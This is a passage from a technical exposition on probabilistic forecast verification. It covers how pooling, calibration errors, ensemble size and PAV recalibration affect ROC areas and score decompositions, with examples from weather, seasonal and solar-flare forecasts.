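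S₀′(f)/S₁′(f) = −f/(1 − f)

where the primes denote slopes. If the score is equitable, a forecaster who always states f must have the same expected loss for every f when the event occurs at its base rate π. The slope of (1 − π)S₀(f) + πS₁(f) is then zero everywhere, so

S₀′(f)/S₁′(f) = −π/(1 − π)

The first ratio changes with f and the second doesn't, so no score can satisfy both.

The proof assumes that the losses change smoothly with the forecast. An exception without this property is the score that assigns a loss of 1/π to an event with a forecast below π, and 1/(1 − π) to a non-event with a forecast of π or more. An honest forecaster can't improve on this score by hedging, and all constant forecasts have an expected loss of 1. In the long run, the average loss is the miss rate plus the false alarm rate at a threshold of π, so it depends on only one point of the ROC curve. But the score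 is not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether each forecast is below π, not on its exact value.

The theorem doesn't cover the ROC area, because the ROC area isn't an average of separate losses. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspected that the conflict extends to all measures, but left the question open. They were right about strictly proper scores. Suppose a forecaster believes that each of several independent events has probability π. A strictly proper score must give a forecast of π a better expected value than any other constant forecast, but an equitable score must give all constant forecasts the same expected value.

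A score can be both proper and equitable if it need not be strictly proper. The Mann–Whitney count is proper for any set of events, and it is equitable because all uninformed forecasts have the same expected score. The ROC area also has both properties when the events are independent. This is possible because it gives the same score for always forecasting 33 per cent as for always forecasting 50 per cent, a difference that a strictly proper score has to penalise. Jolliffe and Stephenson regard propriety as more fundamental, and equitability as largely irrelevant for probability forecasts.

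## When calibration errors do change the measured ROC area

A calibration error does not change the ROC area if the same strictly increasing function distorts every forecast in the record. Many published areas pool forecasts from places with different calibration errors, so no single function describes the distortion. Forecasts that should differ can also come out equal, because a small ensemble can produce only a few distinct probabilities. Either problem can change the area by as much as a real improvement in the forecasts would.

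### Two stations without skill

Suppose an inland and a coastal weather station each have 100 days of records. It rained on 10 of the days inland and on 50 at the coast. The forecaster always gives a 10 per cent chance of rain inland and 50 per cent at the coast. These forecasts are calibrated, but they don't vary from day to day at either station, so the ROC area at each station is 0.5.

Pooling the 200 days gives 60 rainy days and 140 dry ones, which make 8,400 pairs. The table shows how the pairs score with these forecasts, and again with the coastal forecast lowered to 5 per cent.

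| Rainy day | Dry day | Pairs | Score, coast at 50% | Score, coast at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland | Inland | 900 | ½ | ½ |
| Coast | Coast | 2,500 | ½ | ½ |
| Coast | Inland | 4,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Inland | Coast | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| Pooled ROC area | | | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The forecaster scored 0.74 only by knowing that the coast is rainier, which is common knowledge among residents. That score is still relatively good by the Met Office's rule of thumb.

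Lowering the coastal forecast from 50 to 5 per cent, while the other station's stays at 10, reduces the pooled ROC area from 0.74 to 0.26. Each station's own ROC curve is unchanged, with an area of 0.5. This calibration error affects the pooled area because it reverses the order of the two forecasts, which no increasing function can do. The pooled Brier skill score also falls, from 0.19 to −0.29. Its earlier positive value, like the ROC area of 0.74, came only from the difference in base rates between the stations, because the reference forecast was the pooled base rate of 30 per cent.

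For any number of places, the pooled area is a weighted average:

A = Σₛ Σₜ p(s | x = 1) p(t | x = 0) Aₛₜ

Here Aₛₜ is the average score of the pairs with an event at place s and a non-event at place t. The weights are the share of all events that occur at s and the share of all non-events that occur at t. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of medical prediction models, gives this formula for two groups of patients.

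If forecasts from K places with equally long records and the same base rate are pooled, only one pair in K compares two occasions at the same place. A global 2.5-degree grid has about 10,000 points, so the ROC area pooled over it is based almost entirely on comparisons between different places. Pooling does no harm if the places have the same climate and the same forecast errors. Otherwise, the pooled area may depend more on the differences between places than on the information the forecasts give about a particular day or season.

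When the forecasts have some skill, local errors usually lower the pooled area less than in the two-station example. In Kharin and Zwiers' analogue with a correlation of 0.5 and warm seasons as the event, every place has an area of 0.73, whether or not the model is biased there. If the model is half a standard deviation too warm at half of the places and correct at the rest, the pooled area is 0.71. If the bias is a whole standard deviation, the pooled area falls to 0.66. Measuring each run against the model's own average at that place restores the pooled area to 0.73.

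### Hamill and Juras on varying climates

In 2000, the meteorologist Thomas Hamill and colleagues published a ROC curve for wind forecasts five days ahead that looked much better than experience suggested. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, traced such results to pooling.

They imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Temperatures on both islands vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of α on one island and −α on the other. Each day's forecast is an ensemble of 100 random draws from the island's own climate, and the event being forecast is a temperature above zero. If α is zero, the pooled forecasts correctly show no skill. As α grows, the skill scores rise, even though the forecasts are still random draws.

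When α is 1, the event happens on 84 per cent of days on the warm island and 16 per cent on the cold one. The pooled ROC skill score is then 0.68 and the Brier skill score is about 0.46. Hamill and Juras add that this effect makes it harder to compare models, because good and mediocre forecasts both score close to 1 if the islands are different enough.

Pooling also changes how much each place counts. In another of their examples, forecasts for one island are worthless and those for the other have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. The event, a temperature above 2, is rare on both islands when their temperatures vary equally. Tripling the standard deviation on the well-forecast island makes the event happen there on 26 per cent of days, and that island then supplies 92 per cent of all events. The pooled scores rise although the correlation has not changed on either island.

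For real forecasts, Hamill and Juras used a different measure, the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes-or-no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. They examined forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the mainland United States for 25 winters. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled all the grid points, and about 0.28 when they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain occurs and averaged the groups' scores.

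Results from other fields show the same effect. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) uses an artificial map on which the east–west coordinate predicts where points are dense, with an ROC area of 0.73. The density is uniform within each of the map's two subregions, where the ROC areas are 0.47 and 0.50. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) simulated pairs of data sets with equal ROC areas but different shares of positive cases and a bias in one set's scores. The ROC area of the combined data could be higher or lower than that of each set. For some combinations the two effects cancelled, so an unchanged area does not prove that there is no bias.

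### Separate areas or local events

Hamill and Juras' main remedy is to compute the ROC area separately for each group of samples with a similar base rate, then average the areas in proportion to the number of samples:

A_avg = Σₖ (nₖ / N) Aₖ

For the two stations this gives 0.5, whether the coastal forecast is 50 or 5 per cent. But it requires enough events in every group, because an area computed from three or four events is very noisy, and the area cannot be computed for a place with no events.

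The alternative is to define the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature in the top tenth of those recorded locally. Seasonal forecasters already do this when they set the cut-offs for their three categories from each place's past records. But a local definition does not remove forecast errors that differ between places. Redefining the event may also fail to answer the researcher's original question, as Hamill and Juras acknowledge. For example, a heat warning at a fixed 25°C concerns a temperature thought to be harmful anywhere, however often it occurs.

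They also recommend running the same calculation on forecasts that use only the local climate, to check whether these get a skill score of zero, before scoring real forecasts.

Pooling can obscure which of two forecasts is better even when the event is equally common everywhere. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with two locations, where the event is a value in the top 5 per cent of the local climate. Forecast A has a correlation of 0.85 with the outcome at both locations and forecast B has 0.80, so A has the higher ROC curve at each. But B's values vary twice as much at one location as at the other. Under two published methods of pooling, the pooled curves cross, and B seems the better choice for some users.

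They found the same with real two-day temperature forecasts for a point near Shetland and another in eastern Greenland. ECMWF's physics-based model had a higher ROC curve than GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, at each point, but the two models' curves crossed when the forecasts for both points were pooled.

Pic and colleagues recommend recalibrating the forecasts at each location before pooling them. Their method merges neighbouring forecast values wherever the event became less frequent as the forecast rose, and replaces each value with the observed frequency. They then combine corresponding points of the local curves, matched for instance by how often each forecast leads to a warning. They proved that a forecast with the higher curve at every location also has the higher combined curve.

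This makes the comparison fairer, but for short records it may make all the forecasts look better than they are. As with the six forecasts from the start, merging values that were in the wrong order raises the area without adding information. Such gains can easily occur by chance in a seasonal record of 30 or 40 years.

### Ties and missing parts of the curve

An ensemble of 50 runs can give 51 different probabilities, but for a rare event most of the forecasts are zero. If an event and a non-event both had a forecast of zero, the pair counts as a tie and scores half a point, even if the weather maps on the two days looked nothing alike.

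On the ROC diagram, the lowest useful threshold is "at least one run predicts the event". Any lower threshold means warning every time, so the curve goes in a straight line from that point to the top right corner. The straight-line area is the area under points joined in this way. Gneiting and Vogel point out that a user can reach any point on one of these lines by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

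The number of points alone can make a large difference to the measured area. Atger (2001), in *Verification of intense precipitation forecasts from single models and ensemble prediction systems*, compared ECMWF's ensemble of 51 runs with a single run of the same model, using forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in 12 hours at French rain gauges. A single run either predicts the event or doesn't, so it has only one point on the diagram, with a hit rate of 0.29 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. That point lay close to the ensemble's curve, and Atger judged the two systems' overall performance very similar. Yet the straight-line area is 0.62 for the single run and 0.77 for the ensemble, even when the ensemble's area is computed from only its points for "at least one run" and "at least two runs".

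The extra points are useful to people who want to act on a small risk, but they don't show that the ensemble ranks the weather better at the threshold the single run uses.

How much of the curve is missing depends on the base rate. For calibrated forecasts, the slope of the ROC curve at a threshold q is the likelihood ratio L, which equals 1 when q is the base rate π, roughly halfway along a typical curve. The lowest threshold above zero for an ensemble of M runs is 1/M. So if the base rate is 1/M, or 2 per cent for 50 runs, about half the curve is missing. Seasonal categories with a base rate of 33 per cent are far from this limit, since even nine runs can give a probability as low as 11 per cent.

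### Fitting a binormal curve

To fill in the missing part, analysts often fit a binormal curve. They assume that some underlying quantity is normally distributed both before events (with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁) and before non-events (with μ₀ and σ₀). The hit rate H and false alarm rate F then satisfy

Φ⁻¹(H) = μ + σ Φ⁻¹(F)

where μ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and σ = σ₀/σ₁. This is a straight line in the transformed rates, so a line fitted through the observed points gives μ and σ. The area is the probability that a draw from the event distribution exceeds one from the non-event distribution. The difference between two such draws is also normal, which gives

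A = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Suppose an ensemble has a hit rate of 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 0.005 when at least ten runs predict the event, and a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.05 when at least one does. The straight-line area is 0.78. The binormal curve through these points has μ = 1.63 and σ = 0.83, and the area under it is 0.89. If a finer set of probabilities adds a third point on the fitted curve, with a hit rate of 0.78 and a false alarm rate of 0.15, the straight-line area rises to 0.85 and the fitted area stays at 0.89.

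The fitted area therefore depends less on the number of steps, but it relies on an extrapolation. When nearly all the points are in the bottom left corner, small errors in them can change the slope of the line considerably. Gneiting and Vogel also note that a binormal curve is concave only if σ = 1. For any other value, part of the curve implies that the event becomes less likely as the forecast rises. In the example, that part is too close to the top right corner to matter, but it can be visible when σ is far from 1.

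### Experiments with heavy rain

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), in *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, tested both areas on ECMWF's 50-run ensemble, using a year of observations from weather stations around the world. The event was more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours, which has a base rate of about 1 per cent. Most of their experiments changed the forecasts in a known way to check whether each area responded as it should.

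| Change | Straight-line area | Fitted area |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting one day ahead instead of five | +4.8% | +4.2% |
| Adding small-scale variability | +4.5% | no change |
| Adding it with 101 probability steps instead of 51 | +7.9% | no change |
| Starting from 50 runs instead of 10 | +7.4% | +1.5% |

The comparison of lead times is the benchmark. Forecasts for tomorrow are better than forecasts for five days ahead, and both ROC areas are larger for tomorrow's forecasts.

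Small-scale variability matters because the model predicts the average rain over a grid box, while a rain gauge measures it at one point, where the amounts vary more. To represent this difference, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson added a random amount to each run. The distribution of this amount depended only on how much rain the run predicted, so it added no new information about any particular day. But it made more runs exceed 50 mm, so fewer forecast probabilities were zero. The straight-line area rose almost as much as it did when the lead time was four days shorter, while the fitted area was the same to two decimal places.

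The change also improved calibration. So for rare events, correcting the probabilities can raise the measured ROC area, even though the points before and after the correction lie on the same underlying curve.

Drawing two random amounts for each run, to get 100 values instead of 50, raised the gain in the straight-line area to 7.9 per cent. The extra draws were from the same distribution, so the further gain came only from the finer steps.

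To study ensemble size separately, the two researchers took ensembles of 10 and 50 runs and expanded both to 50 values. The fitted area was 1.5 per cent higher for the larger ensemble, but the straight-line area was 7.4 per cent higher. Equalising the number of steps evidently didn't remove the whole effect, probably because the five values from each run in the smaller ensemble tend to fall on the same side of 50 mm, so it still has more forecasts of zero.

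The straight-line area can even be higher for forecasts of the wrong event. When Ben Bouallègue and Richardson used the probability of more than 20 mm to predict more than 50 mm, the straight-line area was higher than with the probability of more than 50 mm itself. The 20 mm probabilities are much too high for the rarer event, but they are less often zero, so they separate days that the correct forecasts leave tied at zero. The fitted area was slightly higher for the correct forecasts.

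The ensemble already contained some of this information. On days when no run exceeded 50 mm, the researchers ranked the forecasts by the ensemble's average rainfall, which split the zero forecasts into 14 levels. The straight-line and fitted areas were then almost identical, and both were close to the fitted area of the original forecasts. In this case, the curve extrapolated from the original forecasts had described discrimination that users could obtain.

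The ensemble average did less well on its own. For rain in the top 1 per cent of the local climate, it had a higher straight-line area than the raw probabilities, but no user would have made better decisions with it, according to the researchers' measure of economic value.

Ben Bouallègue and Richardson also compared base rates by using different regions, seasons and rainfall thresholds. The fitted area rose slightly as the event became rarer. The straight-line area fell once the base rate was below about 3 per cent, because less of the curve remained. Below 1 per cent, both areas were too uncertain to be useful when calculated from the raw probabilities, but splitting the zero forecasts gave steadier results.

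### Comparing two published areas

A centre that reports a ROC area of 0.84 for heavy rain may have a better model than one that reports 0.80, or it may have more runs, finer probability steps or a wider range of climates in its sample. It may also have corrected local biases that the other left in. If one centre fitted a curve and the other joined the points with straight lines, the two areas are not comparable.

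Ben Bouallègue and Richardson recommend that centres state exactly how they turned the ensemble into a forecast and how many steps they used. They also recommend keeping a separate step for every run, because grouping the probabilities into tens loses part of the curve. They prefer the fitted area for judging which system has more information about the weather. Comparing straight-line areas works for this only if both systems use the same kind of forecast with the same steps and have similar biases.

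The straight-line area better shows what users can do with the forecasts as issued. The additional variability helped people whose precautions cost no more than 2 per cent of the loss they would prevent, since they need to act on very small probabilities. If the straight-line area is well below the fitted one, as it often is for rare events, a larger ensemble or better use of the existing runs would probably help. If the two areas are close, finer probability steps won't help much.

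Seasonal maps avoid most of these difficulties because each grid point has its own ROC area and a third of past seasons fall in each category. A difference between two centres at the same point, over the same years, can come from the information in their models' forecasts, the number of model runs or chance. The difficulties return when a centre calculates a single ROC area for a whole region, or forecasts something rarer, such as a drought expected once in 20 years.

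## Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a measured ROC area can also contain some calibration error. Murphy's decomposition separates the two neatly when a forecaster uses a few probabilities many times each, as Ruth and Karl did. But a statistical model may never produce the same probability twice, so analysts have to sort its forecasts into bins.

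The results can depend heavily on the bins. These are the terms for the six forecasts used earlier to draw a ROC curve:

| Number of equally wide bins | Reliability error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.147 | 0.250 |

With ten bins, each of the six forecasts is in a separate bin, so every observed frequency is 0 or 1. The resolution is then as high as for perfect forecasts, and any other six forecasts in separate bins would give the same value. With only one bin, the resolution is always zero.

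Longer records have the same problem to a lesser degree. In their 4,928 forecasts for the Pacific, Stephenson and colleagues found that both terms grew as they added bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

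### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming only that the event does not become less frequent as the forecast probability rises. The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, from 1955, finds the non-decreasing probabilities that best fit the outcomes. The table shows its result for eight made-up forecasts of a warm summer.

| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
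|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm? | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The algorithm starts with each summer as its own group, with a frequency of 0 or 1, and works upwards from the lowest forecast. The summer with a forecast of 0.2 was warm and the one with 0.3 was not, so the frequency falls from 1 to 0. The algorithm merges these two into a group with a frequency of 1/2. The summer with a forecast of 0.4 was not warm either, so the algorithm adds it to the group, and the frequency falls to 1/3.

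The summers at 0.5 and 0.6 were both warm, but the one at 0.8 was not. Merging 0.6 and 0.8 gives a frequency of 1/2, which is still lower than the frequency of 1 at 0.5. The algorithm therefore merges 0.5 too, which gives all three a frequency of 2/3. The frequencies no longer fall from one group to the next, so the algorithm stops.

The groups serve as bins, but the outcomes determine their number and position. No other non-decreasing set of probabilities would do better on these eight summers under the Brier score or any other proper score.

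The recalibrated probability can change sharply from one group to the next. For ECMWF's ensemble of 52 runs at Niamey, the algorithm gave a probability of 12.5 per cent when 9 to 20 runs predicted rain, and 48.1 per cent when 21 to 42 did. Going from 20 runs to 21 therefore almost quadrupled the probability. This jump is probably due more to the short record than to the weather.

### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

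Let S be the mean score of the original forecasts, S_C the mean score after PAV recalibration, and S_R the mean score from always forecasting the observed base rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues define three terms:

MCB = S − S_C

DSC = S_R − S_C

UNC = S_R

It follows that

S = MCB − DSC + UNC

Miscalibration (MCB) is how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve their score. Discrimination (DSC) is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate, and uncertainty (UNC) is the score of that constant forecast. Siegert had already written the terms of the Brier score as differences of this kind. The 2021 paper added a fixed method of recalibration, so that two analysts with the same data get the same terms. The definitions work with any proper score.

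For the eight summers, the Brier score is 0.245 for the original forecasts, 0.167 after recalibration and 0.25 for the base rate. MCB is therefore 0.078 and DSC is 0.083.

Neither the calibration term nor the discrimination term can be negative, because PAV finds the non-decreasing transformation of the forecasts that scores best. Leaving the forecasts unchanged and replacing them all with the base rate are both non-decreasing transformations, so the PAV score is at least as good as the score from either.

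When the observed frequency rises with each forecast value, MCB and DSC equal Murphy's reliability and resolution. They differ when a higher forecast value has a lower observed frequency. In the earlier example, the event followed forecasts of 20, 50 and 80 per cent on 20, 80 and 20 per cent of occasions. Resolution was 0.08, but DSC is only 0.02 because PAV merges the upper two groups. The other 0.06 is information that a user could extract only by reordering the forecasts. DSC is zero for completely reversed forecasts, which meets Mason's objection that such forecasts earn credit for resolution.

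### Concave ROC curves

The same recalibration changes the ROC curve. In the example, the summer with a forecast of 0.8 was not warm, but the two with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 were. As the threshold falls past these forecasts, the original curve moves right and then up, leaving a dent. Recalibration makes the three forecasts equal, which replaces the dent with a straight line.

The result is the concave hull of the original curve, which is the lowest curve that never passes below it and never gets steeper from left to right. Each segment's slope is proportional to the ratio of events to non-events in its group. PAV ensures that this ratio never rises as the threshold falls, so the curve is concave.

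In the example, the ROC area rises from 0.69 to 0.81. The raw area was lower because, in two parts of the forecast range, warm summers became less frequent as the forecast rose. These reversals are errors of calibration as well as order, so the raw area doesn't measure discrimination alone. In their later paper with Vogel, Dimitriadis and colleagues strongly recommend the concave curve for comparing discrimination.

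A concave ROC curve never falls below the diagonal, so anyone who looks only at concave curves could mistake harmful forecasts for useless ones. For example, perfectly reversed forecasts have a raw area of 0, but recalibration sets them all to the base rate, which raises the area to 0.5.

### Three diagrams

The later paper recommends three diagrams. A reliability diagram, with the PAV probabilities as its curve, shows calibration. A concave ROC curve shows discrimination, and a Murphy curve shows how well the forecasts serve users with different thresholds.

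A Murphy curve plots a forecast's average penalty against a threshold θ, and lower is better. At each θ, a hypothetical user acts whenever the forecast is above θ. The penalty is 2θ for a false alarm, 2(1 − θ) for a missed event and zero otherwise.

The area under the curve is the Brier score. If the event happens after a forecast f, only users with thresholds above f miss it, and their penalties add up to (1 − f)². If the event does not happen, users with thresholds below f have a false alarm, and their penalties add up to f². The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. Other proper scores weight them differently, so a forecast whose curve is lower at every threshold is better under every proper score.

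A Murphy curve can reveal faults at particular thresholds. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, examined thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia. Meteorologists at the Bureau of Meteorology often capped the probability just below 30 per cent, to agree with an outlook that said thunderstorms were "possible". This made the official forecasts worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22 and 29 per cent. At other thresholds, the official forecasts were as good or better.

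Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that if two competing forecasts are both calibrated, their ROC curves cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves do. In the proof, F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of the two systems' forecasts that are no higher than x. The gap between the Murphy curves at θ is proportional to the area between F₁ and F₂ to the left of θ, counted as negative where F₁ is higher. The gap between the ROC curves, measured where both systems give warnings equally often, comes from the same area added up from bottom to top instead of left to right. Wherever F₁ and F₂ cross, both sums have covered the same regions and are equal. Between one crossing and the next, each sum only rises or only falls, so either both change sign or neither does.

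If one calibrated forecast has a higher ROC curve than another throughout, which happens exactly when it is sharper, it is at least as good for every user. This connection between ROC curves and value to users fails without calibration. For example, Ruth and Karl have identical ROC curves, but Karl's Murphy curve is never lower than Ruth's and is higher at many thresholds.

Murphy curves are harder to use on real data. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, warns that when two models have similar accuracy, one will rarely be clearly better at every threshold, and that noise in the outcomes makes the models harder to compare. It is also hard to tell from the curve which range of forecasts is at fault.

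### The solar-flare forecasts

The flare forecasts mentioned earlier cover 577 days, and a flare of the chosen strength occurred on 30.3 per cent of them. The table gives the scores of four centres, with MCB and DSC for the Brier score, for which UNC is 0.211. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The misclassification rate is the share of days on which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50 per cent.

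| Centre | Brier score | MCB | DSC | Logarithmic score | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.449 | 0.205 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 | 0.263 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite | 0.273 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 | 0.275 |

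The Korean and Dublin forecasts have similar Brier scores for different reasons. The Korean forecasts score worse than the American ones almost entirely because of weaker discrimination, while more than half of Dublin's gap comes from worse calibration. Recalibration would improve Dublin's score from 0.193 to 0.159, which is better than the Belgian forecasts' score without recalibration, but it would improve the Korean score only to 0.177.

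Whether Dublin's or the Korean agency's forecasts are better as issued depends on the user. Dublin's Murphy curve is lower (better) for thresholds up to about 30 per cent, and the Korean curve is lower above 50 per cent. Dublin does better on the logarithmic score because the Korean agency gave zero probability to at least one outcome that occurred, which makes its average score infinite. The American forecasts have a lower Murphy curve than the Korean ones at every threshold.

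### Recalibrating on the evaluation data

PAV fits its probabilities to the same outcomes that it then scores, so it turns some luck into apparent discrimination. Suppose n different forecasts have no connection with the outcomes. For the Brier score, the average discrimination term is still

π(1 − π)(Hₙ − 1) / (n − 1)

where π is the observed base rate and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For eight summers, four of them warm, this is 0.061, so the 0.083 in the example is unremarkable.

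For a seasonal record of 30 years with ten warm summers, useless forecasts have an average apparent resolution of 0.023 after recalibration. A perfect model with a correlation of 0.5 has a true resolution of only 0.034, so useless forecasts can look fairly good. For the 577 days of flare forecasts, the average is about 0.002, which is small compared with the differences between the centres. It would be somewhat larger if flares cluster in time, because the formula assumes that outcomes fall in random order.

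Overfitting also makes calibration look worse. The mean score and UNC don't depend on the recalibration, so when overfitting inflates DSC, it inflates MCB by the same amount. Loveday and colleagues therefore treat PAV as a diagnostic tool here, and note that evaluating recalibrated forecasts as predictions requires independent data.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead, partly because PAV tends to overfit. In the 30-year example, this would lower the average discrimination of useless forecasts from 0.023 to 0.008. Using a straight line also allowed them to develop tests of whether two forecasts differ in calibration or in discrimination. They applied the tests to surveys of expected US inflation and found that professional forecasters discriminated significantly better than consumers, although the two groups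 were similarly calibrated and their overall scores often did not differ significantly.

A straight line can't fully correct a curved calibration error, so squaring the forecasts would change the measured discrimination even though their order stays the same. An ordinary regression line can also slope downwards, so reversed forecasts can again count as discriminating.

On new data, PAV can reduce discrimination, because it merges forecasts that may have been in the right order. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) extended the decomposition to several categories and tested recalibration methods on seven image classifiers, fitting each method on separate images. PAV lowered the discrimination term slightly, and connecting the groups with sloping lines instead of steps restored it.

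Resin mainly criticized the practice of judging recalibration by calibration error alone. Earlier researchers had recommended a method based on fixed bins because it had the lowest calibration error. For photographs in ten categories, the method reduced the miscalibration term by about 85 per cent, but it discarded so much discrimination that the Brier score more than doubled and the share of wrong classifications rose from 5 to 11 per cent. Resin left possible biases in the PAV estimates for future work.

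### Two measures of discrimination

The ROC area and DSC both ignore strictly increasing distortions, but they measure different things. The difference is easiest to see for calibrated forecasts. Let f and f′ be two forecasts drawn independently at random from the same record. Then, with the Brier score,

ROC skill score = E|f − f′| / 2π(1 − π)

DSC / UNC = E(f − f′)² / 2π(1 − π)

The ROC skill score depends on the average difference between forecasts, while DSC depends on the average squared difference. DSC therefore gives more weight to a few very confident forecasts.

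Suppose an event happens on half of 100 days, and two forecasters, Anna and Ben, are both perfectly calibrated. Anna forecasts a 40 per cent chance on 50 days and a 60 per cent chance on the other 50. Ben forecasts 0 per cent on four days, 100 per cent on another four and 50 per cent on the remaining 92.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| DSC, Brier score | 0.01 | 0.02 |
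| DSC, misclassification rate | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Anna has the larger ROC area, but Ben's discrimination term is twice hers under the Brier score. Under the misclassification rate, which is proper but not strictly proper, Anna has the larger discrimination term. She provides a little information every day, which helps someone who acts when the probability reaches 50 per cent. Ben is more useful to people who act only when they are nearly certain the event will happen, or who relax only when they are nearly certain it won't.

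The area under the concave ROC curve and DSC can rank two sets of forecasts differently only when their curves cross. If one curve is higher throughout, its recalibrated forecasts are better under every proper score, so the two measures give the same ranking.

Loveday and colleagues found such reversals in practice. For the tropical seas one day ahead, the official thunderstorm forecasts had a better Brier score than the automated ones, but the automated forecasts did marginally better under a proper score that counts only the thresholds of 9.5 and 29.5 per cent, which separate the Bureau's outlook categories. In some other parts of Australia, changing the score also changed which system had the higher discrimination term. Loveday and colleagues recommend choosing the score according to the thresholds that matter to users, and consider DSC more suitable for this than the ROC area because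 the analyst can set the weights.

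## Should forecasts be judged by discrimination alone?

Anna and Ben, the two calibrated forecasters at the end of the previous section, suited different users. Badly calibrated forecasts create a further problem, because users may act on probabilities that don't match how often the event happens. Bob Glahn, of the US National Weather Service, made this his main complaint about the ROC in 2004, and the people he criticised replied the following year.

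### Glahn's objection

In his review of *Forecast Verification*, a textbook edited by Ian Jolliffe and David Stephenson, Glahn argued that the purpose of verification is to compare the forecasts people issued with what then happened. Some of the book's contributors suggested recalibrating poor forecasts, or reversing the labels on forecasts that did worse than chance. Glahn thought this was reasonable for someone developing a forecasting system but irrelevant for someone grading past forecasts, since "we do not have the luxury of changing the forecasts we are verifying".

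He then pointed out that badly calibrated forecasts can get as high an ROC score as well-calibrated ones, as happens with Karl's and Ruth's. He conceded that this might do little harm in signal detection, where the method began. But he thought calibration had to be crucial to a forecast's actual economic value.

Those who defend judging forecasts by discrimination alone usually argue that users will notice a bias and allow for it. Glahn called this "a dangerous game" unless the forecasts come from an automated system whose behaviour will stay the same. The provider should also notice the bias and correct it, which would make the user's adjustment wrong.

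### The editors' reply

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2005), in *Comments on “Discussion of Verification Concepts in Forecast Verification”*, conceded much of this. They agreed that most users take forecasts at face value and would never think of recalibrating them. A sceptical user who wanted to would often lack the past observations, or would not know when the forecasting system had changed. They attributed the book's emphasis on developers partly to their choice of authors, many of whom worked at national weather services. They also hoped that more user-oriented methods would reduce providers' conflict of interest in grading their own forecasts.

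They defended the ROC by arguing that anyone with enough past cases can correct poor calibration, but nobody can do much about poor discrimination. The ROC's insensitivity to calibration is therefore a strength as well as a deficiency, much as the correlation coefficient is useful even though it does not measure bias.

They were less sure who should correct the forecasts. The provider is the obvious choice, but users know their own needs better. A user concerned with extreme temperatures might want a different correction from one concerned with ordinary temperatures.

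They answered Glahn's question about economic value by saying that value depends on the base rate as well as on the hit rate and false alarm rate. That is true, but a user can still lose money by trusting Karl, even though he and Ruth have the same ROC curve and forecast for the same days with the same base rate.

### Mason's defence

Simon Mason took up the question for seasonal forecasts in the second edition of the same book. Records are short and signals are weak, so people usually want to know whether the forecasts are worth considering at all. He argues that for this it is enough that an event becomes more frequent as its forecast probability rises, and that how much more frequent it becomes is a separate question.

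The Brier skill score combines resolution and calibration in one number. It is positive only if resolution exceeds the reliability error, which Mason regards as an arbitrary limit on the calibration error. Overconfident seasonal forecasts often fail this test, as the first of his three sets of rainfall forecasts does, and a centre that looked only at the score might discard useful information.

He also has the practical reason that there are only three possible outcomes but many possible forecast probabilities. In 30 years there are about ten warm seasons and 20 others, which is enough for a rough comparison of the forecasts made before warm seasons with those made before the others. If the probabilities come from nine runs, each forecast value occurs in only three seasons on average, which is far too few to estimate how often the event followed it.

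Mason doesn't recommend judging forecasts by discrimination alone. He accepts that the ROC area may be an inadequate summary of quality because it ignores calibration errors, but he calls ignoring them a distinct advantage when other measures accompany the ROC area. He and Glahn therefore both want calibration measured, but they disagree about whether poor calibration should count against a claim that the forecasts have skill.

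Mason warns that forecasts may score well on discrimination because of a trend, even if they miss all the year-to-year variation. In a warming climate, a forecaster who raised the probability of a warm season every year would give many recent warm seasons higher probabilities than older cool ones. He suggests reporting skill separately for the trend and the year-to-year variation.

### A discrimination score for three categories

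The ROC area for above-normal rainfall treats near-normal and below-normal seasons alike. In 2009 Mason and Weigel proposed a generalised discrimination score, D, that uses all the categories at once. D is calculated from pairs of seasons with different outcomes, and is the share of those pairs in which the forecasts correctly indicate the wetter season.

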